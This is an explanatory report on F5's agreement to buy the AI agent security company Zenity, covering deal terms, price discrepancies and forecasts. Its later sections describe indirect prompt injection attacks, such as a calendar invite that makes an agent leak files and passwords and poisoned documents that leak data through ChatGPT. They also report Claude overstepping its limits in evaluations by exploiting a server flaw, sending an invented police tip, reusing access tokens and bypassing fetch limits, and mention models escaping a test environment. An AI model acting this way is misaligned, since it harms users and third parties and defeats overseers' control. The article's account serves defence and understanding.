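# F5's agreement to buy Zenity, an AI agent security company, for $700 million

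## Who are F5 and Zenity, and what is an AI agent?

On 3 December 2026, F5 agreed to buy Zenity, a company that secures AI agents, for about $700 million. F5 is a Seattle company whose products direct and protect traffic to applications. It plans to complete the purchase by April 2027, according to *F5 to acquire AI agent security specialist Zenity for $700M* (Deutscher, 2026), but regulators still have to approve it.

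### An AI agent at work

An AI agent is software in which an AI model plans steps and carries them out by calling tools, programs and other agents. Suppose a sales manager asks an agent to find the customer contracts that expire next month and send each account manager a reminder. The agent's model can only produce text. An ordinary program passes it the manager's request and a list of the tools it may use, which might include a search of the contract database, a staff directory and an email service. The model writes a plan, then a line in a fixed format that names the first tool and gives the query for it. The program reads that line and sends the query to the database.

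The request travels through an API, an interface that lets one program request data or an action from another. Staff use the contract database through screens and buttons, while programs send its API requests such as "list every contract with an end date in January". Say the database returns fourteen contracts. The program adds them to the model's input, and the model produces the next step. Two of the contracts have no account manager, and the agent has no instructions for handling that. It might look up who last wrote to those customers, refer both cases to the sales manager, or skip them. Then it drafts the reminders, calls the email service's API once for each, reads the confirmations and reports that the job is done.

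The database and the email service accept or refuse these requests, often based on the manager's own access rights. Otto (2026) writes in *F5 to buy AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million* that agents call APIs, tools and other agents "often with an employee's authority". The agent's search can look identical in the database's records to one the manager ran herself.

Otto adds that agents act non-deterministically, so the same request can lead to different steps on different days. This is partly because the model writes by choosing among likely next words, usually with some randomness. The agent's steps also depend on what it reads as it works, so one changed entry in the database can change the rest of the job.

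Given the same request, a chatbot might suggest wording for the reminder, but the manager would have to send it. A chatbot's wrong answer does damage only if somebody acts on it, whereas an agent will have sent the emails by the time anyone notices its mistake. Ben Kliger, Zenity's chief executive, drew the same contrast with search engines when he spoke to Gordon (2026), in *SoftBank, Hitachi, LG back Zenity’s $125 million Norwest-led round*: "Agents are connected to every aspect of your enterprise." Kliger sells protection for agents, and many agents have much narrower access than he describes, but his contrast is broadly right.

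A programmer could write a conventional script for the contract reminders in an afternoon, and companies have run such scripts for decades. Like agents, scripts act without a person watching, and many have broad permissions. But a programmer fixes a script's steps in advance, so a colleague can read them and a tester can confirm that the same input always produces the same result. If someone typed "forward this file to the following address" into a contract's notes, a script would copy the words or ignore them, while an AI model may take them as an instruction.

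Companies run agents in several places. Intel Capital's *Zenity Raises $125 Million* (2026), an investor's copy of Zenity's announcement, lists Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT Enterprise, which companies rent as finished products, and agents that companies build themselves on cloud services such as AWS Bedrock. Coding agents and browsers with built-in agents can run on endpoints, which are devices such as employees' laptops. A security team that monitors only one of these places will miss what agents do in the others.

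Companies limit what agents can do with guardrails, which are rules or classifiers that block or change what a model or agent receives, says or does. (A classifier is a program that sorts material into categories, such as harmless and suspicious.) In the contracts example, a simple guardrail would stop the agent from emailing anybody outside the company. Guardrails can also block legitimate work. Gordon describes how two OpenAI models got out of a test environment in 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Hugging Face first asked a leading US lab's model to help investigate, but its guardrails blocked the request, so the investigators used a Chinese open-source model to go through more than 17,000 of the attacker's logs.

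### F5

F5 makes hardware and software that sit between an application and its users. When a customer opens a bank's app, the request for account details may first go through a product like these, which decrypts it, checks it for signs of attack and forwards it to a server with spare capacity. The industry calls this business application delivery.

Accounts of F5 often mention three products. BIG-IP does the work described above on F5's own hardware or as software in a customer's data centre. NGINX is a widely used open-source web server that F5 bought in 2019. APMdigest's *F5 acquires NGINX* records that F5 promised at the time to keep the brand and put more money into the open-source project. Distributed Cloud is a set of services that F5 runs itself and sells by subscription. All three can handle requests to APIs as well as visits from people. An agent calls an API to search a contract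 database or send an email, and if a customer has put F5's products in front of that API, the call passes through them.

F5 is much larger than Zenity. It trades on Nasdaq as FFIV, and SiliconANGLE's *F5 acquires AI security provider CalypsoAI for $180M* (2025) put its revenue at $780 million for one quarter of 2025, 12% more than a year earlier. F5 would pay about $700 million for Zenity, somewhat less than that quarter's revenue.

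"AI is quite a vulnerable technology today," François Locoh-Donou, F5's chairman, president and chief executive, said in *F5 CEO On Massive AI Security Opportunity* (Alspach, 2026). He argued that companies were deploying it at scale anyway because they could not wait for the productivity gains. A few weeks before the interview, F5 had launched its AI Security Platform, a product for discovering, testing and protecting AI models. It drew on two companies F5 had recently bought, CalypsoAI and SurePath AI. F5 intends to build Zenity into the platform.

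F5 has also been buying companies for years in Israel, where most of Zenity's staff work. The Jerusalem Post's *Huge exit* lists four purchases that helped F5 set up a development centre there: Magnifire Websystems in 2004, technology from Crescendo Networks in 2011, Traffix Systems in 2012 and Versafe in 2013.

### Zenity

Ben Kliger and Michael Bargury, the chief technology officer, founded Zenity in 2021. Both had served in Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, and they had worked together at Microsoft. Kliger spent five and a half years there, mostly on cloud security products, and two of his managers later started the security company Wiz, according to Globes' May 2026 profile, *Following in the footsteps of Wiz*. Before Microsoft, he was one of the first twenty employees of Fortscale, a startup that looked for attacks in users' behavior on company networks, similar to what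 Zenity now does with agents.

Zenity originally secured "low-code" and "no-code" applications rather than AI agents. Calcalist's *Zenity comes out of stealth with $5 million Seed round* (2021) describes that business and does not mention AI. Low-code and no-code platforms, such as Microsoft's Power Platform, let people with little or no programming skill build applications from ready-made parts. A payroll clerk can use one to make a time-saving form that pulls up staff records, and the security team may never know about it.

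Intel Capital's *Zenity Raises $16.5 Million Series A to Enhance Low-Code/No-Code Security* (2023) lists the dangers as data leaks, implicit sharing and misuse of identity. One careless choice can cause all three. If the clerk's form connects to the staff database with her login and she shares the form with her department, everyone who opens it may be able to read whatever she can. Zenity's first product scanned the low-code platforms for such applications, showed the security team which ones existed and how risky they were, and let the team set guardrails.

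An agent that uses an employee's login presents much the same problem, except that the software now also chooses its own steps. Zenity moved toward agents because the makers of the low-code platforms were adding generative AI to them. The 2023 announcement describes this as a complication. Thirteen months later Zenity (2024) introduced itself as "the leader in securing agentic AI" and listed low-code applications last among the things it protected. Bargury had meanwhile shown at Black Hat, a security conference, how attackers could take control of Microsoft 365 Copilot without first breaking into anyone's account. Kliger told Globes that the road from low-code protection to the present product "was already short", and the sequence of announcements supports this. In 2021 Zenity had not really foreseen agents, but it was working on a problem that they later made much bigger.

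It is hard to tell how much bigger from Zenity's own figures. In 2024 its researchers counted nearly 80,000 agents, apps and automations built with low-code tools in the average large enterprise, and found some kind of vulnerability in over 62% of them. That total includes ordinary apps, so the number of agents is unclear. By May 2026 Kliger was speaking of "millions of agents in every organization", but he did not explain how Zenity had counted them. A company with 50,000 employees would need forty agents per employee to reach even two million.

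Investors put money into Zenity in four main rounds:

| Date | Round | Amount | Led by |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Seed | $5 million | Vertex Ventures and UpWest |
| September 2023 | Series A | $16.5 million | Intel Capital |
| October 2024 | Series B | $38 million | Third Point Ventures and DTCP |
| August 2026 | Series C | $125 million | Norwest |

These add up to $184.5 million, which matches the total of about $185 million in Calcalist's *Zenity raises $125 million Series C*. Microsoft's venture arm, M12, also invested before the Series B. Zenity's announcement does not give the amount, but it is unlikely to have been large, because the amounts above already account for nearly all of the reported total. SoftBank Vision Fund 2, Qumra Capital, Hitachi Ventures and LG Technology Ventures joined in the last round. About $10 million of that round went to employees and founders who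 sold some of their shares.

Zenity therefore raised more than two thirds of its total funding four months before it agreed to be sold. Kliger would not tell Gordon what valuation the August investors had accepted, but Globes' *F5 to acquire Israeli cybersecurity co Zenity for $900m* (2026) puts it at $500 million, up from $15 million at the seed round. According to the same article, each founder holds 10% of the shares, Vertex about 15% and Intel Capital 12% to 13%. Kliger had publicly described a different plan in May, when he said the aim was "to ring the bell on the Nasdaq", that is, to list Zenity's shares there.

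Reports of Zenity's size differ, mostly because the company was growing. It had 52 employees at the time of the Series B, according to Calcalist's *Zenity raises $38 million Series B to protect AI copilots*. Reports from May and August 2026 give about 230 employees, about 150 of them in Israel, and those from December give about 260, with 160 in Israel. Kliger put annual revenue at "tens of millions of dollars" in August and said that it had tripled in each of the past two years. Zenity had not published financial accounts that could be used to check these claims.

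Sources disagree about where the company is based. Otto calls it a New York company, while Gordon and Globes place it in Tel Aviv. Either answer is defensible, because Zenity does its research and development in Tel Aviv and runs sales and operations from New York, where Kliger moved in 2023 to be nearer his largest customers. Its funding announcements carried a Tel Aviv dateline in 2023 and 2024 and a New York one in 2026.

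Zenity says most of its customers are large enterprises of the kind found in the Fortune 500 and Global 2000 rankings, many of them in regulated industries such as banking, health care and energy. In its August announcement, it names only one customer, the Japanese telecoms company SoftBank Corp., and gives no total. SoftBank Corp.'s security chief praises the product in the announcement, but his company belongs to the same group as the SoftBank fund that had just invested in Zenity.

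## What was agreed, and what will it cost F5?

On Thursday 3 December 2026, F5 and Zenity signed a share purchase agreement at an announced price of about $700 million, well below the first price reported publicly. The Israeli business newspaper Calcalist had reported on 30 November that the companies were discussing a sale for about $1 billion in cash and stock. A day later, Faisal (2026) noted in *F5 in Talks to Buy AI Agent Security Startup Zenity* that neither company had confirmed the talks and that they could still fall through.

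The same day, F5 put out a press release, which Targeted News Service redistributed. It also reported the agreement to the US securities regulator on Form 8-K, which listed companies use for major events between regular reports. InsiderPost's *F5 to acquire Zenity for $700 million* (2026) is an AI-written summary of both documents. Such summaries can contain mistakes, but Otto and Deutscher both give the same price, Otto also gives the same closing date, and Deutscher gives the same loan size.

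F5 expects to complete the purchase between January and March 2027, the second quarter of its fiscal 2027. Until the deal closes, Zenity remains a separate company, and regulators could still delay or stop the sale.

### The terms

F5 would buy all of Zenity's issued shares, which would give it the whole company, including its customers, staff and any liabilities. In an asset purchase, a buyer can choose only the products or patents it wants.

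The $700 million is a cash-free, debt-free price, meaning it assumes Zenity has no cash or debt and will be adjusted at closing for what Zenity actually has. If Zenity had $50 million in cash and no debt, F5 would pay the shareholders $750 million but would get the $50 million in cash, so the business would still cost it $700 million. If Zenity had no cash and owed $50 million, the shareholders would get $650 million and F5 would be responsible for the debt. EconoTimes' *F5 Plans to Acquire Zenity for Approximately $700 Million* (2026) mentions "customary adjustments", which in most company sales also cover working capital. For example, if a seller had built up cash by delaying payments to suppliers for three months, the price would be reduced to offset the benefit.

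On top of this price, F5 would give Zenity's employees retention equity, which is F5 stock meant to keep them from leaving. Employees usually earn this kind of stock over several years and lose any they haven't yet earned if they resign. US accounting rules treat stock that people earn only by staying as pay for future work, so F5 has good reason to keep it out of the purchase price. Each new share would still slightly reduce existing shareholders' portion of F5's profits.

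F5 plans to pay with cash it already has and a new senior unsecured term loan of up to $500 million. The Jerusalem Post names Bank of America as the lender. A term loan is a lump sum that the borrower repays by a fixed date. "Senior" means the lender is repaid before junior lenders if the borrower goes bankrupt, and "unsecured" means F5 would not pledge particular assets that the bank could seize. If F5 borrows the full $500 million, it will need about $200 million of its own money for the rest of the price, plus an amount equal to any cash Zenity holds.

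The agreement has no financing condition, so if the bank withdrew the loan, F5 would still have to find the money elsewhere and complete the purchase. This matters more to Zenity's shareholders than to F5, because it removes one of the usual ways a buyer can back out.

### $700 million or $900 million?

Several Israeli news sites put the price at about $900 million. Globes breaks this down into $750 million in cash and $150 million in stock. *F5 покупает израильский стартап Zenity за $900 млн* (2026), a Russian-language report on NEWSru.co.il, gives the same total but splits it into $700 million for the company and about $200 million in stock to retain employees. *חברת F5 רוכשת את זניטי הישראלית במזומן ובמניות במעל 900 מיליון דולר* (2026), a Hebrew report on News1, puts the total at more than $900 million, including retention grants. The Jerusalem Post reports roughly $900 million before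 retention equity and nearly $1 billion after it.

| Report | Price | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| InsiderPost, from F5's filing | About $700 million | All issued shares, cash-free and debt-free |
| Globes | $900 million | $750 million in cash, $150 million in stock |
| NEWSru.co.il | About $900 million | $700 million, plus about $200 million in retention stock |
| News1 | Over $900 million | Cash, stock and retention grants |
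| The Jerusalem Post | Roughly $900 million, nearing $1 billion | The higher figure adds retention equity and "additional components" |
| Calcalist, on the talks | About $1 billion | Cash and stock |

Most of the gap between F5's and Globes's figures could come from what each of them counts. Globes's cash figure is $50 million higher than F5's. Of the $125 million that investors paid in August, roughly $115 million reached Zenity. The company may be spending more than it earns, as most fast-growing startups do. Even if it lost $8 million a month from August to March, it would have close to $60 million left, plus anything that remained from earlier rounds. Under a cash-free, debt-free agreement, F5 would have to pay extra for that cash, and the sellers would receive about $750 million or a bit more. Globes does not explain its figure this way, but the assumptions this explanation requires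 are plausible.

The $150 million in stock could be the retention equity. Spread over Zenity's 260 employees, it would average about $580,000 each, although the founders would probably get a large part of it. That is a lot to pay people to stay, but it isn't absurd for a buyer that needs these particular engineers to connect two complicated products.

Globes reports in one sentence that investors as well as employees will receive F5 stock, which does not fit this explanation. A venture capital fund does no work for F5 after the sale, so any stock it received would be payment for its Zenity shares and should already be included in the $700 million. But Globes first says in the same sentence that the investors will be paid in cash, so "investors" may be a mistake for "founders". If it is not a mistake, some of the $150 million must be something other than retention equity, and the two accounts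 of the price do conflict.

NEWSru.co.il might look like a second source for the retention explanation, but I would be wary of counting it as one.

It repeats Globes' figures for the founders' stakes and the main investor's return, and its $200 million is exactly the difference between Globes' $900 million and F5's $700 million. The reporter may simply have subtracted one from the other.

The total price is still unclear. News1 includes the retention grants in its $900 million, while The Jerusalem Post adds them on top, so at least one of the reports is wrong. The Jerusalem Post also does not explain what its "additional components" are. The total could be near $1 billion if Zenity has about $100 million in cash and the retention equity is worth $200 million, but F5's announcements do not confirm either amount.

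Calcalist's $1 billion figure may be for the same package, counted differently. Faisal (2026), in *F5 to Buy AI Agent Security Startup Zenity for $700 Million*, warns against comparing it directly with the announced price, because it included both cash and stock, while the $700 million excludes the retention equity. F5 could also have negotiated the price down, but a $300 million cut in three days would be unusual.

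Even if all of Globes's figures are right, $900 million would overstate the cost to F5's shareholders. F5 would get the extra $50 million in cash back, because it would be in Zenity's bank account. The cost would then be $850 million, made up of $700 million for the business and $150 million in stock.

### What the founders and investors would receive

Assaf Gilead's English and Hebrew reports on the sale for Globes differ on what the founders would receive. According to the English report, Kliger and Bargury would each get about $100 million in cash, plus tens of millions of dollars in stock. According to the subheading of the Hebrew report, *אקזיט סייבר* (גלעד, 2026), they would each get about $100 million in cash and stock combined.

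The Hebrew version fits Globes' other figures better. Each founder holds 10% of the shares, and 10% of $750 million is $75 million. Another $25 million in stock would bring that to $100 million. For each founder to receive $100 million in cash alone, the cash price would have to be about $1 billion, unless their stakes are larger than Globes reports. NEWSru.co.il matches the English article, but it seems to rely on Globes, so it adds little evidence.

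Globes also gives the main investors' stakes. The amounts below are those percentages of the $750 million in cash that Globes reports. They are approximate, because investors' shares often carry special rights that change how the owners divide the money.

| Shareholder | Stake, according to Globes | Share of $750 million |
|---|---|---|
| Ben Kliger | 10% | $75 million |
| Michael Bargury | 10% | $75 million |
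| Vertex | About 15% | About $112 million |
| Intel Capital | 12% to 13% | $90 million to $98 million |
| Third Point Ventures | About 10% | About $75 million |
| DTCP | About 10% | About $75 million |
| UpWest | 5% to 6% | $38 million to $45 million |

These stakes add up to about 73%. The remaining 27% would belong to employees and other funds, including Norwest and the others that first invested in August.

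Vertex would make 20 to 30 times its original investment, according to Globes. That is plausible, but it requires Vertex to have supplied most of the $5 million seed round, since $112 million is 20 to 30 times an investment of roughly $4 million to $5.5 million. Vertex's return on its total investment in Zenity will be lower, because Intel Capital lists it among the existing investors that joined the August round, at a much higher price.

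### How much more is Zenity worth than in August?

Deutscher, citing Calcalist, calculates that F5 would pay $200 million more than Zenity's August valuation of $500 million, an increase of 40% in under four months. Globes compares the $500 million with its own figure of $900 million and concludes that Zenity's value has nearly doubled.

Neither comparison is quite like for like, because a startup's valuation normally includes its cash, while F5's $700 million excludes it. If the $500 million was a valuation after the new money came in, it included about $115 million of new cash, so investors valued the business itself at $385 million or less. F5's price would then be at least 80% higher. That would make Globes' "nearly doubled" about right, although Globes based it on a $900 million figure that includes stock that is probably pay for staff. If the $500 million was the valuation before the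 new money, the increase would be closer to 40%.

The August investors would do less well than that. They own part of Zenity's cash as well as part of the business, so their return depends on the full $750 million. They would gain about 50% in a few months if the $500 million included their money, and a little over 20% if it did not.

### F5's new forecasts

F5 changed its forecasts for fiscal 2027 when it announced the purchase. It had issued the earlier ones in October.

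| Fiscal 2027 | October forecast | December forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue growth | 8% to 9% | 9% to 10% |
| Operating margin | 33% to 35% | Low end of that range |
| Adjusted earnings per share | $18.00 to $18.30 | $17.25 to $17.55 |

Zenity accounts for around three fifths of the increase in F5's revenue forecast. F5 expects about $20 million from Zenity before the fiscal year ends in September 2027, and it raised its growth forecast by one percentage point. At the 2025 rate of $780 million a quarter, or $3.12 billion a year, that point would be worth about $31 million, and Zenity's share would be 64%. If F5's revenue for fiscal 2026 was $3.5 billion, the point would be worth $35 million and Zenity's share would be 57%. Deutscher reports that F5 attributed the rest to "increased visibility" into the year, which roughly means that it is more confident about sales of its existing products.

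The revenue forecast depends little on the deal. Each month's delay in closing would cost F5 about $2 million to $3 million in revenue from Zenity, or around a tenth of a percentage point of growth. Losing the whole $20 million would lower growth by about 0.6 points, less than the width of the forecast range.

The effect on profit is bigger. The Jerusalem Post reports that the purchase would lower F5's operating margin by one percentage point. Operating margin is the share of revenue left after the costs of running the business but before interest and tax. Adjusted earnings per share would fall by 75 cents at both ends of the range, which would lower the midpoint by 4.1%, from $18.15 to $17.40.

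According to Deutscher, F5 cut its earnings forecast because it will have to invest in combining the two companies' technology. A rough calculation suggests that this explains only about half of the cut. If revenue is $3.12 billion in fiscal 2026, the old forecast of 8.5% growth and a 34% margin would give F5 an operating profit of about $1,151 million. With 9.5% growth and a 33% margin, the profit would be about $1,127 million. That is a 2% fall, half the size of F5's cut to its earnings forecast.

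Interest could account for most of the remainder, which is about $24 million before tax. Reports of the loan's terms do not include its interest rate. At an assumed 6%, borrowing $500 million for six to nine months would cost $15 million to $22 million. F5 would also lose perhaps $4 million to $6 million in earnings on $200 million of its own cash. The total would be $19 million to $28 million.

The same rough figures imply that F5 expects its costs to rise by about $55 million, since its revenue would rise by $31 million and its operating profit would fall by $24 million. Some of that increase may have nothing to do with Zenity. But Zenity's salaries and the engineering work are the obvious causes, and they would cost far more than the $20 million that Zenity brings in this year.

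Adjusted earnings probably understate the cost as well, because US technology companies usually exclude stock-based pay from them. If F5 does so here, the retention equity will affect the forecast only through the number of shares, and F5 will report the expense in its GAAP earnings instead.

F5 does not expect its margin to start growing again until fiscal 2029, but it expects Zenity to add to revenue growth in the longer term.

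There is little evidence of how investors reacted. NEWSru.co.il reported that F5's shares rose about 17% in evening trading after the announcement, having dropped 33% the previous month on its quarterly results. It gives no share prices, and it dates the results to November, while Faisal says F5 reported in October. A 17% rise would also be surprising for a company that had just lowered its profit forecast, although the higher revenue forecast might have reassured investors after such a fall. After-hours trading is often light, and prices can be quite different the next morning.

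### How expensive is Zenity?

Buyers often compare the price of a young software company with its annual revenue, because it may have no profit. If the purchase closed on 1 January, F5 would own Zenity for nine months of fiscal 2027. The $20 million of revenue in F5's forecast would then equal $26.7 million a year, and the $700 million price would be about 26 times that. If the purchase closed on 31 March, F5 would earn the $20 million in six months, which equals $40 million a year, and the price would be 17.5 times annual revenue.

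| Closing date | Months in fiscal 2027 | Annual revenue implied | Price as a multiple of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | 9 | $26.7 million | 26 |
| 31 March 2027 | 6 | $40 million | 17.5 |

Adding $150 million of retention equity to the price would raise the multiples to about 32 and 21. All of these figures depend on the assumptions that Zenity earns its revenue evenly over the period and that F5 has forecast it accurately.

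Zenity's own claims suggest that F5 may be forecasting cautiously. In August, Kliger claimed "tens of millions of dollars" in annual revenue, which should mean at least $20 million. He also said Zenity had tripled its revenue in each of two years. At that pace, revenue doubles in about seven and a half months, so $20 million a year in mid-August would become $40 million a year by the end of March. Zenity would then earn $20 million in the next six months even if it stopped growing, and about $27 million if it kept up the pace. An earlier closing would give F5 more revenue.

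So F5's $20 million is lower than Kliger's description implies. Growth may have slowed, or F5 may have chosen a figure it is confident of beating. The two companies may also be measuring different things. Startups often quote the annual value of the contracts they have signed, while F5 can only count revenue as it delivers the service. These explanations can't be checked without Zenity's accounts, which are unpublished.

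If Zenity's revenue was at least $20 million a year in August, investors at that time valued the company at no more than 25 times revenue. F5 is paying a similar multiple, between 17.5 and 26. The higher price would then mostly reflect Zenity's growth since the summer, and F5 would not have needed to offer an especially generous multiple to stop Zenity from pursuing its planned Nasdaq listing.

The multiple is still high, so F5 needs Zenity to grow a great deal. If F5 wants an annual operating profit of 8% on its $700 million, Zenity would have to earn $56 million a year. At F5's own margin of about 33%, that would take annual revenue of around $170 million, four to six times the present rate. Tripling once more and then doubling would be enough. Zenity has grown faster than that in the past two years, but from a much smaller base, and it would now have to do so while its engineers rebuilt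 the product to work with F5's.

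## How can an agent do harm while staying within its permissions?

F5 needs Zenity to grow quickly, and that growth depends on how many companies decide that their existing security can't handle agents. Most business systems rely on access control, which checks who is making a request and whether that user is allowed to take the requested action. An agent can pass all these checks and still do something its owner never wanted. In a blog post that Otto quotes, Kunal Anand, F5's chief product officer, wrote that "a perfectly valid request can still be the wrong action."

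When the agent that reminds account managers about expiring contracts queries the database, the database applies the sales manager's access rights and returns any contract she may read. The request doesn't include a reason, so if the agent were about to send the contract's prices to a competitor, it would make the same request and get the same answer. The email service would then check whether the manager may write to people outside the company. She does so every day, so the message would go through. The harm comes from combining the two steps, and each system checks only one of them.

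Access control has the same weakness with people. A salesperson who is about to join a competitor can usually download the customer list, because her job requires her to read it. Companies accept this risk because most employees don't want to steal, and those who steal may lose their jobs or go to prison. These deterrents don't work on an agent, which can also read far more files in an hour than a person.

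Software without an AI model can also do harm while staying within its permissions. In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software, that had permission to write to the folder holding a computer system's billing records. A user who lacked that permission told the compiler to save its output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the records. Hardy called the compiler a "confused deputy" because it used its own authority on behalf of someone who lacked it. The user had to know the right file name to confuse the compiler, but an attacker can try to confuse an AI agent with ordinary sentences.

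Companies can limit the damage by giving agents narrower permissions. Blocking outside email wouldn't interfere with the contracts agent's work, because it only writes to colleagues. But an agent that answers customers' questions has to email people outside the company, and an assistant that can't open its user's files is of little use. Some of the harm that security companies blame on agents comes from employers granting too much access. Even with sensible permissions, though, an agent that is allowed to send email can still send a harmful one.

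### From a calendar invite to leaked passwords

Anand's example of such an attack starts with a calendar invite. The attacker hides an instruction in the invite and sends it to an employee. When she later asks her agent for something routine, such as a summary of tomorrow's meetings, the agent reads the invite and follows the instruction as though she had given it. It then exposes files and passwords from the systems it can access.

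| What the agent does | What access control asks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the invite | May this employee read her own calendar? | Allowed |
| Opens files and saved passwords | May she open them? | Allowed |
| Sends the contents to an outside address | May she send data there? | Allowed |

Anand says that "every step was permitted, but the intent was not followed." He also points out that the attack doesn't require a click. In ordinary phishing, the attacker has to persuade a person to open a link or type in a password, and companies train their staff to be suspicious. In this attack, the employee may never look at the invite.

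Anand was making the case for a $700 million purchase, but Zenity Labs, the company's team of more than 30 threat researchers, has demonstrated an attack very close to the one in his example. According to the announcement that Intel Capital republished, the researchers showed that one malicious calendar invitation could hijack Comet, a browser with a built-in agent made by the AI company Perplexity. They used it to get into an unlocked vault in 1Password, a password manager that stores a user's logins in encrypted form and opens them when she proves who she is. The attack didn't have to break 1Password's encryption, because the user had already unlocked the vault and the agent was working in her browser.

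Zenity Labs also showed that uploading a poisoned document to ChatGPT could make it leak sensitive company data. The document exploited ChatGPT's connections to services such as Google Drive and Microsoft's SharePoint, which companies can set up so that ChatGPT can answer questions about their files. An employee might upload a poisoned brochure from an unfamiliar supplier just to get a summary. She would have permission to read the brochure and the company's files, and ChatGPT would be using the connections she had set up.

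The announcement also mentions a critical vulnerability in Microsoft Copilot Studio, a tool companies use to build their own agents. Zenity profits when customers worry about findings like these, but a demonstration is still better evidence than a forecast because the product's maker can repeat it and see whether it works. A demonstration shows that an attack is possible but doesn't establish whether criminals have used it.

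### Why a model takes data for a command

These attacks are forms of prompt injection, which is text written to make an AI model that reads it treat it as a command. Security researchers call the attack indirect if the attacker leaves the text in an invite, a document or a web page for the agent to find, rather than typing it into the chat.

The attack works because the program that runs the agent joins the company's instructions, the employee's request and the text of the invite into one long sequence, and the model produces what should come next. Developers mark where each part begins and train the model to give the company's and the user's instructions more weight. This makes the model less likely to obey a stranger's text, but it is a learned tendency rather than a fixed rule like those in conventional programs, so it can fail.

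Databases once had a similar problem. An attacker could type a database command into a website's search box, and a badly written site would pass it to the database to run. Programmers reliably solved this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never runs the text. AI models have no equally firm separation, because commands and data both reach them as language.

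An agent can't ignore every instruction in the material it reads. If an employee tells her agent to deal with her inbox, it should probably act on a colleague's email asking for last month's sales figures, but it should not act on an identical email from a stranger. The agent therefore has to consider who sent each message and what its user would want.

Attackers have started to use indirect prompt injection outside the laboratory. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks, which suggests they think the method is worth their time. The hidden text is evidence of attempts, but it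 doesn't show how often agents have paid.

### A dangerous combination

An agent can leak secrets to an outsider if it has access to private data, reads content that outsiders can write, and has a way to send data out. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. The agent in the calendar example meets all three conditions because it can open the employee's files, reads invites that anyone can send her, and can contact outside addresses.

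Removing any one of them prevents that kind of leak. If the agent could not send anything out, the hidden instruction might still spoil its summary of tomorrow's meetings, but the attacker would not get the files. If it had no access to private data, it might send the attacker something, but nothing secret. If it read only what the employee had written, the attacker would have no way to give it instructions.

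All three are hard to remove in practice because they are much of what makes an agent useful. A recruiter's agent has to read applications from strangers, compare them with confidential salary bands and write back. Companies may also overlook ways for data to leave. Blocking email isn't enough if the agent can open web pages, because it can send data out in the address of a page it requests. The contracts agent reads more outside text than it might seem to, because customers may have written parts of the contracts and their notes.

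The combination is also a guide only to data theft. The websites that Zscaler found could work without access to anyone's private files, as long as an agent read their text and had the means to pay. An agent that can delete records could do serious damage without sending any data out. Microsoft gives a broader list of warning signs, saying that many agent risks arise when an agent can read untrusted content as instructions, chain tools together, act with someone else's identity and keep going across sessions and systems.

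### Harm without an attacker

Agents can also overstep when nobody has tried to trick them. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described several such cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which it published on 9 October. It sorted them into four categories:

- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
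- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It used URL shortening services to get around limits in its fetch tool, with which it retrieves web pages.

The tasks that the report describes in detail were jobs such as searching the web, analysing scientific data, filling in forms and collecting data, according to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on a Korean forum for AI developers. None of them called for an attack. Most of the cases involved what Anthropic calls persistence. When Claude couldn't finish a task as given, it worked around the obstacle instead of stopping.

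Persistence is usually a good quality in an agent. If the staff directory is down, the sales manager would want her contracts agent to try again or look for an account manager's address in old emails, but not to log in with an administrator's password it found in a shared document. An agent that has learned to finish its tasks may not reliably tell which ways of getting past an obstacle are acceptable.

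The false police tip is the clearest example of harm within permissions. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Claude sent the police an invented tip through a form. A tip form has to accept messages from strangers, so access control could hardly have stopped it. The URL shorteners are a less obvious example. They supply short addresses that forward to longer ones, so a check on the address an agent requests may miss where the request ends up. Claude had permission to fetch pages, but used it to get around a limit.

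Running commands through a software flaw is different, because the server's owner never meant to let anyone do that. Getting the restricted data falls somewhere in between. Rijo describes Claude reusing access tokens, which are strings of characters that a program presents in place of a password. A server generally accepts a valid token, even from someone it wasn't issued to, so a request can look legitimate in the server's records when the caller had no right to make it.

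Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact, and it considers them much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it reported in July and September. Some involved websites run by federal, state and local US government agencies, so Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It also turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm its security and monitoring measures.

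Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's judgement of the impact, because it withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request. The cases also don't show whether this happens once in a thousand tasks or once in ten million, which a company planning to use Claude would want to know. But they are good evidence that ordinary tasks can lead an agent to do things its developer did not intend, since Anthropic had little to gain from inventing embarrassing stories about its own product.

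Anthropic thinks clearer instructions might have prevented some of the failures, according to the Korean summary. The evaluation tasks could have specified which systems Claude should work on, what it was allowed to do and where the network's limits were. But people often give agents vague tasks, and Anthropic accepts that it can't rely on them to be precise, so it also uses further training and classifiers.

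An injected instruction is a piece of text, so a filter might find it before the agent acts. When Claude overstepped by inventing a police tip, there may have been no suspicious text to find. A security team could have caught it only by comparing the action with the task, which requires knowing what the task was. Zenity's product is meant to supply this kind of knowledge.

### The OWASP list

The best-known list of these dangers is the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, released on 9 December 2025. OWASP is a non-profit that has long published a list of the main security risks in web applications, which many programmers learn in training. OWASP (2025) says that more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners worked on the list for agents.

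Five of the ten entries directly concern agents that misuse the access they have. The definitions below draw on TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* and on the announcement *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), which also supplies the examples.

| Risk | What goes wrong | Example in the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack (ASI01) | Malicious content changes the agent's goal or its decisions | EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot |
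| Tool misuse and exploitation (ASI02) | The agent misuses a legitimate tool because of ambiguous prompts, excessive permissions or poisoned input | Amazon Q, a coding assistant |
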